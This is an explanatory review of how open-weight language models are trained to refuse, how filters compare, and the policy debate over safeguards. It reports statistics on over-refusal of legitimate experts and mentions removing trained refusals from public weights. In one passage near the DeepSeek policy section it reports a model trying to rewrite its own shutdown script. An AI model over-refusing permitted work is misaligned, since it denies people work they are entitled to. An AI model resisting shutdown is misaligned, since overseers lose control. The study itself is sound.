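# Safety Tuning of Open-Weight Language Models: Its Cost to Legitimate Experts, and How Filters Compare with Trained Refusals

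## How a language model is made to decline requests

A large language model is a neural network that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic offer most of their models in hosted form, so users reach them only through the provider's servers, where the provider can filter and log requests or withdraw access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that people often call such models open source, although most releases leave out the training data and pipeline.

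Developers usually train their models to decline requests they consider harmful, such as requests for help with a weapon or a break-in. The same training can make a model refuse people with lawful reasons to ask. Those most affected work closely with dangerous material. Security staff analyze attacks to stop them, life scientists culture pathogens, chemists need to know which reagents are explosive or poisonous, and clinicians ask about overdoses. AI safety researchers are also affected because they need harmful text as test material. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, built a collection of harmful prompts in 60 languages and report that a model with strong safety training will probably refuse even to translate one. So they had to remove the dangerous phrases, translate the rest, and fill the gaps in the new language.

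### From predicting text to refusing

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of the weights (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The result is a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions like it, depending on what usually followed such text in the data. Developers can influence later behaviour even at this stage by leaving documents out. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, from the pretraining data for these two open-weight models, released in August 2025.

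Instruction tuning comes next. The developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers, which turns a model that continues text into an assistant. Preference training then refines it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank several answers to the same request, a second network (the reward model) learns to predict their rankings, and the language model's weights are adjusted to favor answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. It trains on requests that each have a preferred and a rejected answer, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one while keeping the model close to its starting point. According to figures Türkoğlu cites for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, instruction tuning and preference training together took less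 than 2% as much computation as pretraining.

Safety tuning is training done after pretraining to make a model decline harmful requests or soften its answers to them. It uses the same methods as other training at this stage, but with different data. The developer adds harmful requests followed by refusals to the example answers, and adds preference pairs in which a refusal is preferred to an unsafe reply. A refusal that the model itself then produces is called a trained refusal. Training makes certain openings, such as "I can't help with that", very probable after certain kinds of text, but the model contains no list of forbidden subjects.

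The difficulty is teaching the model which kinds of request to decline. If every training example that mentions an exploit ends in a refusal, the model can fit the data perfectly by refusing any request that mentions one. Developers therefore add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Neuwinger and colleagues make these from the same templates as the harmful requests, replacing the phrases that make a prompt harmful with innocent ones, so that two nearly identical prompts call for opposite responses. The model may answer some of these harmless requests in full. The researchers label others "bounded" because a useful answer must still leave out some harmful detail.

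The wording of the refusals used in training matters too. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which documents a small language model, found that the model assigned low probability to refusals written by people, and that training on them inflated its refusal rate and made it forget other things. Training on refusals the model had generated itself had neither effect.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the training recipe of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The recipe has 2.1 million example answers and about 150,000 preference pairs. One safety collection, CoCoNot, supplies 10,957 of the answers and 2,203 of the pairs. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter version at each stage with harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and counted the answers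 that gave substantive help. The base model gave such answers 39.0% of the time, the model after instruction tuning 3.0%, and the finished Instruct model 3.9%. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the figures were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Most of the drop came with the example answers, and later training reversed a little of it. These stages also taught the model a great deal besides refusing, so the drop does not measure the effect of the safety data alone.

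A developer can also do instruction tuning without training the model to refuse harmful requests, which produces a "helpful-only" model. OpenAI made helpful-only versions of gpt-oss-120b to find out how dangerous malicious users could make the model, and did not release them.

Refusal training in its plain form teaches two outcomes, comply or refuse. For GPT-5, a hosted model, OpenAI moved to something more graded. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, first train on examples of three responses: a full answer, a general answer that stays within limits, and a refusal that suggests alternatives. They then reward each answer with the product of two scores between 0 and 1, one for helpfulness (h) and one for safety (s):

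r = h × s

A response that clearly violates the policy has a safety score of s = 0 and gets no reward, however helpful it is. As a hypothetical example, suppose a bare refusal scores 1 for safety and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a general explanation without operational detail scores 1 for safety and 0.6 for helpfulness. The explanation gets three times the reward, so training pushes the model toward it.

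### One question, two kinds of safeguard

The graded approach is mainly for dual-use requests, whose answers would serve both legitimate work and misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a question that a teacher or an attacker might ask about the weaknesses of national plans against biological threats.

A security analyst removes a malicious program from an office computer, but it is running again after a restart. She asks a language model how the program keeps running after a restart, which security professionals call persistence. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) observe in *Defensive Refusal Bias* that a defender's question about a persistence mechanism uses the same language as an attacker's.

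A model that relies only on trained refusals responds using only the text of the conversation: the user's question, anything she wrote earlier, and any standing instructions from the operator of the service. It cannot check who she is. The same weights produce both answers and refusals, so there is no separate step that anyone could inspect or adjust. If she asks a security question, she may get a proper explanation, general advice about keeping software up to date, or a flat refusal. The developer largely determined which of these she gets months earlier, when it chose the training data. An operator can influence the response through the standing instructions, but reliably changing what the model refuses requires training it again.

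The same question could also go to a model with one filter on its input and another on its output. A filter is a separate check that can block or reroute what goes into or comes out of a model. The input filter examines her question before the model starts, so it has little more to go on than the model had, because it sees the same words and there is no reply yet to judge. If the question passes, the model writes a reply, which gives the output filter new evidence to examine. The output filter can let through an explanation of where such programs hide and how to remove them, but block a reply that contains finished code for installing one.

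Many filters are classifiers trained on thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. Others are guard models, which are language models trained or instructed to act as filters and are often open-weight. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that an ordinary classifier has no access to the policy behind its labels and can only infer it from the examples, so changing the policy requires retraining. The guard model gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy and the text to be judged, and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so the operator can change the rules by editing the policy. The model is slower than a classifier and needs more computation, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform it. OpenAI combines the two in its hosted services for sensitive fields such as biology. A small, fast classifier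 flags nearly everything related to the field, and a slower reasoning model reviews the flagged text.

Whoever runs the server chooses the filter's policy, sets how certain the filter must be before it acts, and decides whether it then blocks the exchange, logs it or sends it to a human reviewer. The operator may also have information that no prompt contains, such as whose account the question came from, and could relax the filter for an analyst whose employer it has checked, which is the idea behind vetted access. Trained refusals and filters can be used together. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recommends layering safeguards because each one fails in some cases.

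### When anyone can download the weights

Suppose instead that the analyst downloads an open-weight model and runs it on her employer's machines. She gets the trained refusals, because they are in the weights, but no filters unless she installs them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call external tools of this sort trivial for such a user to disable. No provider logs her question, and she has no account to suspend. Many organisations choose open-weight models partly because sensitive data stays on their own premises.

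Optional filters still have some use. Tse and colleagues value guard models released with the weights because they protect against accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated actors, and give companies that build products on the model a starting point. OpenAI warns that some businesses using gpt-oss will have to add their own safeguards to match the protection around its hosted models. A company that serves an open-weight model over the internet can filter and log much as any other provider can, though a customer who dislikes its filters can use the same weights elsewhere.

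A developer cannot recall open weights once people have downloaded them. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, after outside testers found it excessively flattering and liable to encourage self-harm. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. Third parties can also remove the trained refusals from public weights. Even so, safety tuning and the filtering of pretraining data are the only safeguards that a developer can be sure a new user starts with.

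### Three costs and two kinds of error

The complaint that safety tuning makes models worse for experts covers three different losses. One is what researchers call a safety tax, in which the model reasons or calculates less well on every task, even on subjects unrelated to harm. Türkoğlu describes a broader effect, the alignment tax. Preference training lowered InstructGPT's scores on some standard language tests, and mixing pretraining updates back in recovered only part of the loss. That training aimed at following instructions in general, so the lower scores are not evidence about refusals in particular.

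Over-refusal is a narrower loss, in which the model declines a safe and legitimate request that it could have answered well. The analyst loses one answer, but she knows this and can look elsewhere.

An answer that complies but withholds detail is harder to notice than an outright refusal. Campbell and colleagues call this degraded assistance, meaning generic guidance that avoids actionable details, and a reward like the one for GPT-5 is designed to produce some of it. The user may assume the model can't do better, and sometimes that is true. A thin reply from gpt-oss to a virology question may result from its filtered pretraining data, in which case changing the model's refusals would not improve the reply. Studies also count these answers differently. Campbell and colleagues combine degraded assistance and outright refusals in a single figure, whereas a test that checks only for refusal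 phrases would miss degraded assistance.

Any safeguard that sorts requests can block a harmless one (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative). *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on that model family, says that XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts that imitate the form or vocabulary of unsafe ones. The results below are invented to illustrate a test of that size.

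| | Refused or blocked | Answered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 190 | 10 (false negatives) | 200 |
| Harmless requests | 25 (false positives) | 225 | 250 |

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the safeguard wrongly blocks, here 25 out of 250, or 10%. The false-negative rate, the share of harmful requests it lets through, is 10 out of 200, or 5%. If one request in a thousand were harmful, the same safeguard would block 95 harmful requests in every 100,000, along with 9,990 harmless ones. The false-positive rate would be much lower on ordinary traffic, because few people ask questions that resemble the safe prompts in XSTest, but a malware analyst asks such questions routinely.

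Real data often allow researchers to count only one kind of error. Campbell and colleagues counted 291 refusals by two hosted models and one open-weight model among 2,390 requests that student teams made while defending computer networks in a sanctioned contest. Every request was legitimate, so all 291 refusals were false positives, a rate of 12.2%, and there were no harmful requests that could have produced false negatives.

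Neuwinger and colleagues measured how often current open-weight models answer harmful prompts unsafely and how often they refuse harmless ones, using translated harmful prompts and their harmless counterparts. GPT-OSS-20B gave unsafe answers to 0.4% of the harmful prompts and refused 31.8% of the harmless ones. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct gave more unsafe answers (13.7%) but refused fewer harmless prompts (4.6%). Qwen3.5-27B had low rates of both, at 0.4% and 3.5%. The refusal rates for harmless prompts are probably too high, because safety experts who checked a sample of the prompts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels.

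## Three views on where the safeguards should sit

A developer that publishes a model's weights has already chosen, for everyone who downloads them, how to balance the risk of harmful answers against the refusal of harmless requests. People who build and study these models disagree about whether the developer should make that choice. Some would leave it to the deployer, meaning whoever runs the model, whether an analyst with a copy on her own machine or a company that serves it to customers. Others want the developer to train refusals in, so that every copy starts with some protection. Several companies worry more about what a model can do than about what it refuses, and would keep the most dangerous abilities out of public weights until they have evidence that release is safe.

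The dispute reached US national politics in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had come close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost, and that the Trump administration was weighing action against open-source models. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies, but not Anthropic, signed a letter dated 24 July urging the government not to restrict these models.

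The letter was about whether companies may publish weights, not how much the published models should refuse. OpenAI signed it, yet its GPT-OSS-20B refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts in the test by Neuwinger and colleagues.

### Leave the limits to whoever runs the model

Eric Hartford, who publishes altered versions of open models, stated this view early and bluntly in *Uncensored Models* in 2023. He begins with how the open models of that time had learned to refuse. Their makers had trained them on answers from ChatGPT, so models that OpenAI had neither built nor released picked up ChatGPT's refusals. Hartford found that the inherited limits broadly matched American popular culture and American law, with a liberal political lean. A developer in another country who started from such a model got those limits too, whether or not they suited its users.

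He gives four reasons for wanting models without built-in refusals. First, he thinks there is no single correct set of values to train in, so Democrats, Republicans, Christians and Muslims each deserve a model that suits them. Second, refusals interfere with lawful work, such as writing a novel with a torturer in it, and with curiosity, since wanting to know how a bomb works is very different from building one. Third, he owns his computer and expects software on it to do what he asks, just as his toaster does. Fourth, he wants alignment to be "composable", so that people can add the limits they choose to a model that has none.

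Hartford calls it "unarguably a good thing" for popular public web chatbots to resist dangerous questions, and he adds that refusals protect the company politically and legally. But he objects to putting refusals in the weights, where they also restrict people who aren't offering the model to the public.

The appeal to ownership supports a right to alter a model that one has downloaded, which open weights already give him, but it does not show that the developer has to alter the model for him. The appeal to cultural difference also has a problem, which one of his readers pointed out in the comments. Someone who tries to rid a model of bias must first decide which answers are biased, and may replace the model's bias with his own.

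Composability matters more for experts, and a little set notation shows why. Let M be the requests that the model will answer and F the requests that a deployer's filter lets through. The user gets answers only to requests that are in both sets:

A = M ∩ F

A deployer can make A smaller by tightening the filter, but no filter can make A larger than M, because a filter cannot write an answer the model has refused to write. The same weights can therefore serve both a school and a malware laboratory if the model answers what the laboratory needs and the school adds a strict filter. If the developer trains the model to the school's standard, the laboratory has to alter the weights or use another model.

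The view also rests on the argument that trained refusals stop a larger share of lawful users than of attackers. Third parties can remove the refusals from public weights, and anyone can download the altered copies. Someone planning a crime has no reason to avoid these copies, but a bank's security team may have to, because the bank has approved a particular model and may forbid its staff to run an altered one from a stranger. Suppose 1,000 people, ten of whom mean harm, put the same dangerous-sounding question to an open-weight model, and it refuses them all. If nine of the ten attackers and 90 of the 990 lawful users then get the answer from an altered copy, the refusal has stopped one attacker and 900 lawful users.

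Those numbers are invented, and real evidence supports only part of the argument. The contest data from Campbell and colleagues confirm that defenders run into refusals, but they include no requests from attackers, so they cannot show that attackers get round refusals more easily than defenders do.

The Next Web observed that the signatories of the July letter were making the same argument that Anthropic, on the other side of the quarrel, had made in June 2026. That month, a US export-control order restricted two of Anthropic's hosted models by nationality. Anthropic could not practically enforce such a rule on a shared cloud service, so it switched both models off worldwide. It protested that the capability prompting the order was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Next Web commented that such a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow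 the rules.

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay from November 2023, had already taken the point further. It argues that limits on open release would leave powerful models only with people rich enough to train them and people willing to steal them. The essay is about restricting the models themselves, but critics of trained refusals make the same inference, that a rule does harm if it binds only the people who obey it.

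The July letter, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), relies on an older precedent. It opens with the programmers who shared their code in the 1980s, and whose successors wrote software that now supports most of the internet and runs in the US military. The comparison supports sharing weights more than it supports releasing them without refusals. An old, flawed copy of a web server mainly endangers its owner, whereas an old copy of a capable model remains useful to an attacker even after its developer publishes better ones.

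Hartford went on to make other models, including Dolphin and Samantha. Thinking Machines Lab, which trains its own models, now supports part of his case. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (31 July 2026) acknowledges that every model, including the company's own, carries the assumptions and biases of the people who trained it. The company says one benefit of open weights is that others can inspect and revise those choices. It does not go nearly as far as Hartford on dangerous abilities.

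Put together, the case for leaving the limits to deployers runs as follows:

1. Lawful users need different things from a model, and its developer cannot know at release who will run it.
2. A deployer knows its users better and can add a filter to a model that answers, whereas no filter will get an answer out of a model that refuses.
3. People intent on misuse get round trained refusals, while most lawful users put up with them.
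4. Developers should therefore release open weights that refuse little, and deployers should add whatever limits their own users need.

The argument needs two more premises to reach its conclusion. The first is a limit on the damage that the stopped attacker could have done. Turning away 900 lawful users to stop one attacker is justified if he would have released a virus, but not if he would have defaced a website. The second is that deployers actually add filters. Hartford tells users that they are responsible for what they do with a model's output, as they are with a knife or a car. That assigns blame after the harm, but it does not protect a teenager who is talking to an unfiltered chatbot.

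### Train refusals into the weights

Most of the 990 lawful users in the example would not be experts. Some would be children, some in distress, and some customers of a small company that had built a chatbot on an open-weight model without further thought. For a few of them, a refusal that points to other help may be the best available answer.

AI as Normal Technology's *Model alignment protects against accidental harms, not intentional ones* draws the distinction this view depends on. The essay credits reinforcement learning from human feedback with preventing accidental harm to everyday users and calls it essential to the commercial success of chatbots. But because adversaries can bypass it, the essay argues that we should stop regarding it as a cure for every kind of harm. Someone who holds this view can accept nearly everything Hartford's side says about attackers, because the refusals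 are meant for people who are not trying to defeat them.

The argument then has these steps:

1. Most people use an open-weight model as its developer shipped it, either directly or inside a product, and many of the companies that build such products add no filter.
2. The harm that these people face is mostly accidental, such as dangerous advice that they did not know to distrust.
3. A refusal in the weights reaches every one of them without any work by the deployer.
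4. Those who need a model that refuses less are fewer in number and better able to find one.
5. Developers should therefore ship open weights with trained refusals, even though a determined user can remove them.

Interconnects' *Open-source LLMs' harmlessness gap* was an early reply to models of the kind that Hartford publishes. One of them, Wizard-Vicuna-30B-Uncensored, came with a notice that it was a demonstration and could produce harmful output. The article argued that people would deploy such models despite the notice once the models were capable enough. As a first step, it proposed that public leaderboards for open models also score bias, fairness or alignment, which the rankings had left out, to give developers a reason to care about them.

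The large developers have since acted as though they agree. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 with trained refusals and warned that some businesses would need their own safeguards. A paper from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models under the permissive MIT licence, similarly advises developers who build services on open-source models "to adopt comparable risk control measures" (quoted by tech360.tv). DeepSeek's December 2026 policy lists the model's own safety ahead of any external guardrail. According to Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, the company pursues this by checking and cleaning its pretraining data and then by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on labelled examples. DeepSeek describes the filters on its servers as a complement to that training.

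Tech360.tv also reports that a technical standards body associated with China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has warned that open release can carry a model's vulnerabilities into the applications other companies build on it. Trained refusals carry over in the same way. If a hundred companies build on one set of weights and only ten install a filter, the developer's refusal training is the only safeguard for customers of the other ninety.

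OpenAI and DeepSeek advise businesses to add safeguards, presumably because they expect that some otherwise wouldn't, but their warnings don't show how many deployers actually add no filter. The claim that experts can easily find another model holds for a hobbyist with a good graphics card, but much less well for the bank's security team, whose employer decides what it may run.

Developers have an incentive to make models refuse too much. If a model gives a harmful answer, reporters and regulators can hold its developer responsible, but the developer may never hear about a toxicologist who loses an afternoon because the model refused to help her. Refusals give a company legal and political cover, as Hartford remarks, and the company benefits from that cover even when a refusal protects nobody.

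A developer could try to satisfy both sides by publishing two versions, one that refuses and one that mostly does not. Some developers already release base models, which partly meet this need, but an expert who wants an assistant has to train one herself. The helpful-only version of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI kept in-house, is much closer to what Hartford asks for. If an ability is dangerous enough, however, publishing a second version without refusals would not satisfy the side that wants safeguards.

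### Keep the most dangerous capabilities out of public weights

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to the July letter on 27 July 2026. Supporters of open weights had accused Anthropic of wanting to ban open-weight models. Amodei wrote that the company has never called for a ban and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He also opposed forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open-weight models, partly because the people he fears are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. That reason is a form of the argument that rules bind only those who obey them.

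Amodei mainly fears that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks publishing weights makes no difference to that danger. To counter it, he proposes tighter controls on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). He also fears that models will be misused for cyberattacks and biological attacks, or will have serious alignment problems of their own. He thinks open-weight models may be riskier in these respects, wherever they come from, because developers can hardly apply guardrails to them or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them after release. His third proposal, which addresses these risks, is mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

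Amodei disputes two claims he finds in the letter: that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as the American vaccine programme Operation Warp Speed showed. In software, a defender who finds a flaw first can often close it, so the argument that open models favour defenders could hold for computer security but not for viruses. Amodei claims only that the opposite of the letter's assumption is at least as likely, and he wants to settle the question by testing.

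His position is milder than its critics suggest. He does not specify in advance which test results should keep a model's weights private, and he accepts that new training methods may make open weights safer. His company does have a commercial interest in the outcome, since it sells access to hosted models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), published two days before the letter, reported that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, saw a risk of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for rivals to release models. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, adds that the July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, which it says was unrelated to open weights, counts against keeping capable models closed. His company's interest does not make his argument false, but it is a reason to look for people who reach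 the same conclusion against their own interest.

Thinking Machines Lab is one such case, since it releases open-weight models itself. Anyone can own, run and customize its two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, for free, and the company fears that without strong open models, the skill of building AI will be concentrated in a few laboratories. Yet it rejects indiscriminate release. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reported in April 2026 it had used to find thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser. The model also wrote working exploits without human guidance. Defenders could use such a system to find and patch flaws first, but attackers could use it to speed up attacks on the many machines that nobody has patched yet.

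Thinking Machines Lab makes release depend on both the model and the world it enters. The company asks which harmful tasks the model can complete, how easily people could use it for them, and what happens if someone removes the guardrails. It also asks whether organisations can patch their systems early and catch attacks in progress, and whether researchers have built defensive tools that use AI. The company acknowledges that defenders need capable models to prepare, but that every widening of access also includes some people who will misuse them.

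The company proposes releasing models in stages. A developer might begin with monitored access through its own servers, let customers fine-tune the model there without receiving the weights, and give vetted defenders access before the public. At each stage, it would choose the most open option that the evidence supports. A model held back today could become safe to publish unchanged once defences improve. The company adds that the stages must move quickly, or defenders will be learning from a model less capable than what attackers already have.

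Thinking Machines concluded after internal and external tests that publishing Inkling's weights was unlikely to add material risk beyond what existing open-weight models already posed. A known weakness of this kind of standard is that if every developer checks only whether its model is much riskier than the strongest one already public, each release can pass while total risk keeps rising, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Thinking Machines partly allows for this by calling such a finding important but insufficient, and it also considered whether Inkling's ease of customization would make harmful abilities easier to use.

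DeepSeek has gone furthest in turning the idea into a procedure. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of its systemic-risk policy that reaffirmed its commitment to open weights. According to Cheng, DeepSeek's reasons are that open weights speed up research, let outsiders inspect how a model behaves, keep sensitive data under local control, and reduce dependence on any single point of failure. The policy covers the risks of cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the model.

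As ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) explains, DeepSeek now approves a model for its hosted service and for open release separately, so passing one review does not settle the other. The company compares each candidate with the strongest downloadable model and with the leading closed models, and does so for each kind of risk on its own. A model with mediocre average scores could still be the most dangerous one available in biology. The comparison puts it in one of three tiers:

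| Tier | The model's level in a given kind of risk | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | An analysis of how close the model comes to red lines, meaning levels of risk it must not reach; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; consideration of a phased release; approval by an ethics committee |
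| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented margin of safety |

DeepSeek will publish an L1 model unless the assessment reveals a problem, but at the higher L3 tier it will withhold a model unless the analysis shows a safety margin. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* recommends a similar tiered approach for the whole industry, in which openness depends on rigorous risk assessment and demonstrated safety.

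DeepSeek's reasoning about filters is especially relevant because the company both hosts its models and publishes their weights. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company acknowledges the guardrails on its servers do not come with the published weights. It will therefore switch those guardrails off when it tests any model it plans to publish. It had reason to, because Concordia AI, a safety organisation, had just found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's guardrails and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews. This behaviour is different from answering a dangerous question, but the gap shows how much safer a model can look in tests of a hosted service than in tests of the weights alone.

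Even this test may be too lenient. As Liu describes it, DeepSeek removes the safeguards around the service. That leaves the trained refusals in place, and a downloader can remove those too. Thinking Machines went further with Inkling, fine-tuning it to bring out its worst-case capabilities.

Other doubts concern how much the policy binds the company. ChinaTechNews points out that DeepSeek relies on expert judgment rather than fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analyses. Liu questions whether companies will keep self-imposed safety promises that conflict with their commercial interests. The tiers also share a weakness with the test for Inkling. Their point of comparison moves, so a competitor's stronger release could turn an L2 model into an L1 model overnight. According to Cheng, DeepSeek records a model's cumulative contribution to risk as well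 as its marginal one, which could correct for the moving comparison if the committee acts on it.

The shared argument of these companies is about mistakes that nobody can take back:

1. A few capabilities, above all in biology and cyberattack, could let a small number of people do very great harm.
2. Once weights are public, the developer can neither enforce refusals or filters nor recall the model.
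3. On a hosted service, the provider can filter, log, check who is asking and withdraw access.
4. A developer that wrongly holds back a model can publish it later, whereas one that wrongly publishes it cannot undo the release.
5. Developers should therefore keep such capabilities out of public weights until evidence supports release, and serve experts through hosted or staged access in the meantime.

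Holding a model back is less reversible than the fourth step implies. If defenders could have used the model to close a flaw but attackers found it first, publishing the weights a year later does not undo the damage. Thinking Machines insists on moving quickly to try to keep that loss small.

Hosted access also cannot replace open weights for some experts. The security analyst whose employer chose an open-weight model to keep its data in-house cannot send that data to a provider. ChinaTechNews expects that DeepSeek's strongest models may be available abroad only through its servers, with older or lower-risk models left for local use. For experts who must keep their data in-house, withholding the weights could be more limiting than refusals that block some questions, because they could not use the model at all.

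Developers may be able to avoid part of this problem by removing dangerous knowledge from a model before publishing it. Thinking Machines is studying whether changes to pretraining data or later training can do this for abilities that depend on specialized knowledge, and calls it an open research question. Amodei points to work by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on training models in modules. If this works, developers could publish models that are strong in general but weak in, say, virology, though virologists would still need access to something else.

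### The facts on which the views depend

No experiment will settle the whole dispute. Hartford would want a computer that obeys its owner even if refusals cost him nothing, and how small a chance of a catastrophe justifies inconveniencing thousands of scientists is a question of values. Most of the numbered steps above, however, are claims about how models and people behave. The strength of each view depends largely on the answers to six questions:

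1. **Does safety tuning make a model less able in general?** If it does, every user pays for the refusals, including those who never ask about anything dangerous, and the case for training them in becomes much weaker. If it does not, the cost falls on people whose work resembles misuse.
2. **How often do models refuse experts or give them weaker answers?** Frequent refusals in ordinary professional work would support Hartford's complaint. If they are rare, or if a sentence of context usually gets the expert her answer, a protective default is cheap.
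3. **Can developers make refusals more precise?** Better training might let a model turn away the attacker and help the analyst, which would remove much of the reason for leaving limits to deployers. It cannot do so where the two send the same words.
4. **Do filters make fewer mistakes than trained refusals?** Anyone who wants models that refuse little is counting on filters to do the job at least as well. A filter that blocks as many harmless requests would only move the expert's problem from the model to the server, although the server's operator could then adjust it for her.
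5. **What protection is left once the weights are public?** Supporters of trained refusals need them to hold only for people who leave the model as it is. Against someone determined to cause a pandemic that is far too little, and the case for withholding weights turns on whether any safeguard, including the removal of knowledge during training, survives deliberate alteration.
6. **Does vetted access reach the people who need it?** Withholding a capability from the public is much easier to defend if a provider can check an expert's identity within days, reach small laboratories as well as large companies, and turn impostors away. If only well-connected institutions get through, the independent researcher loses the open model and gets nothing in return.

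## Whether safety tuning makes a model less able

Researchers look for a safety tax with tasks that give a model no reason to refuse, such as contest mathematics, graduate-level science questions and ordinary programming. These tests do not detect weaker answers to sensitive but safe questions.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the loss exactly. Let J₀ be a model's average score on such tasks before safety tuning and J₁ its average score afterwards. The safety tax is

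T = max(J₀ − J₁, 0)

The tax, T, is 8 points for a model whose score falls from 60% to 52%, and zero for one whose score rises to 61%. T measures the effect of safety tuning only if nothing else changed between the two scores.

The idea of a safety tax is older than the term. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits Lin and colleagues with the first thorough study of the broader alignment tax, which found that reinforcement learning from human feedback weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. The survey defines the safety tax as an inevitable loss of ability. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a later survey, links the loss to particular ways of training and testing, and warns against assuming that it is unavoidable. Experiments since 2025 mostly support the later view.

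### Adding refusals to a finished reasoning model

The largest losses appear in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained three open-weight reasoning models for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. The models had 32 billion parameters each and all started from the same Qwen model: s1.1-32B, LIMO-32B and a model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger R1.

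They tried two kinds of response. In the DirectRefusal data, which they built themselves, the model's thinking is always the same sentence, "I should not answer this question!", followed by a short refusal. In the SafeChain data, which come from other researchers, the model reasons for several paragraphs about why someone might ask, the relevant law and the possible harm before declining.

The table gives the results for s1.1-32B, in percent. AIME 2024 has 30 problems from an American mathematics contest, GPQA has 198 hard science questions, and MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems. The last column is the share of 1,000 harmful requests that received a harmful answer.

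| | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen model, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers, but it lowered the model's score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at these tests than the Qwen model was before it was trained to reason at length. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points and only halved the harmful answers.

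Huang and colleagues tested the other two models only on GPQA, where DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the DeepSeek model's score by one point, or two questions out of 198. It lowered LIMO-32B's score by 8 points and made the model no safer, since the rate of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. That result fits poorly with the idea that safety tuning trades ability for safety.

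The set-up is also harsher than a large developer would normally use. Every training example was a response to a harmful request, and none gave the model practice in mathematics, whereas the Olmo 3 recipe mixes its safety examples into a far larger set of other answers. Huang and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example answers, and they note that reinforcement learning might have different effects.

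### Why short refusals damage long reasoning

At every token, a reasoning model either keeps thinking or stops and answers. Training on DirectRefusal teaches it 5,000 times to stop thinking after one sentence. The examples are all harmful requests, but the model uses the same weights to work through a geometry problem, and nothing in the data teaches it to stop early only when a request is harmful.

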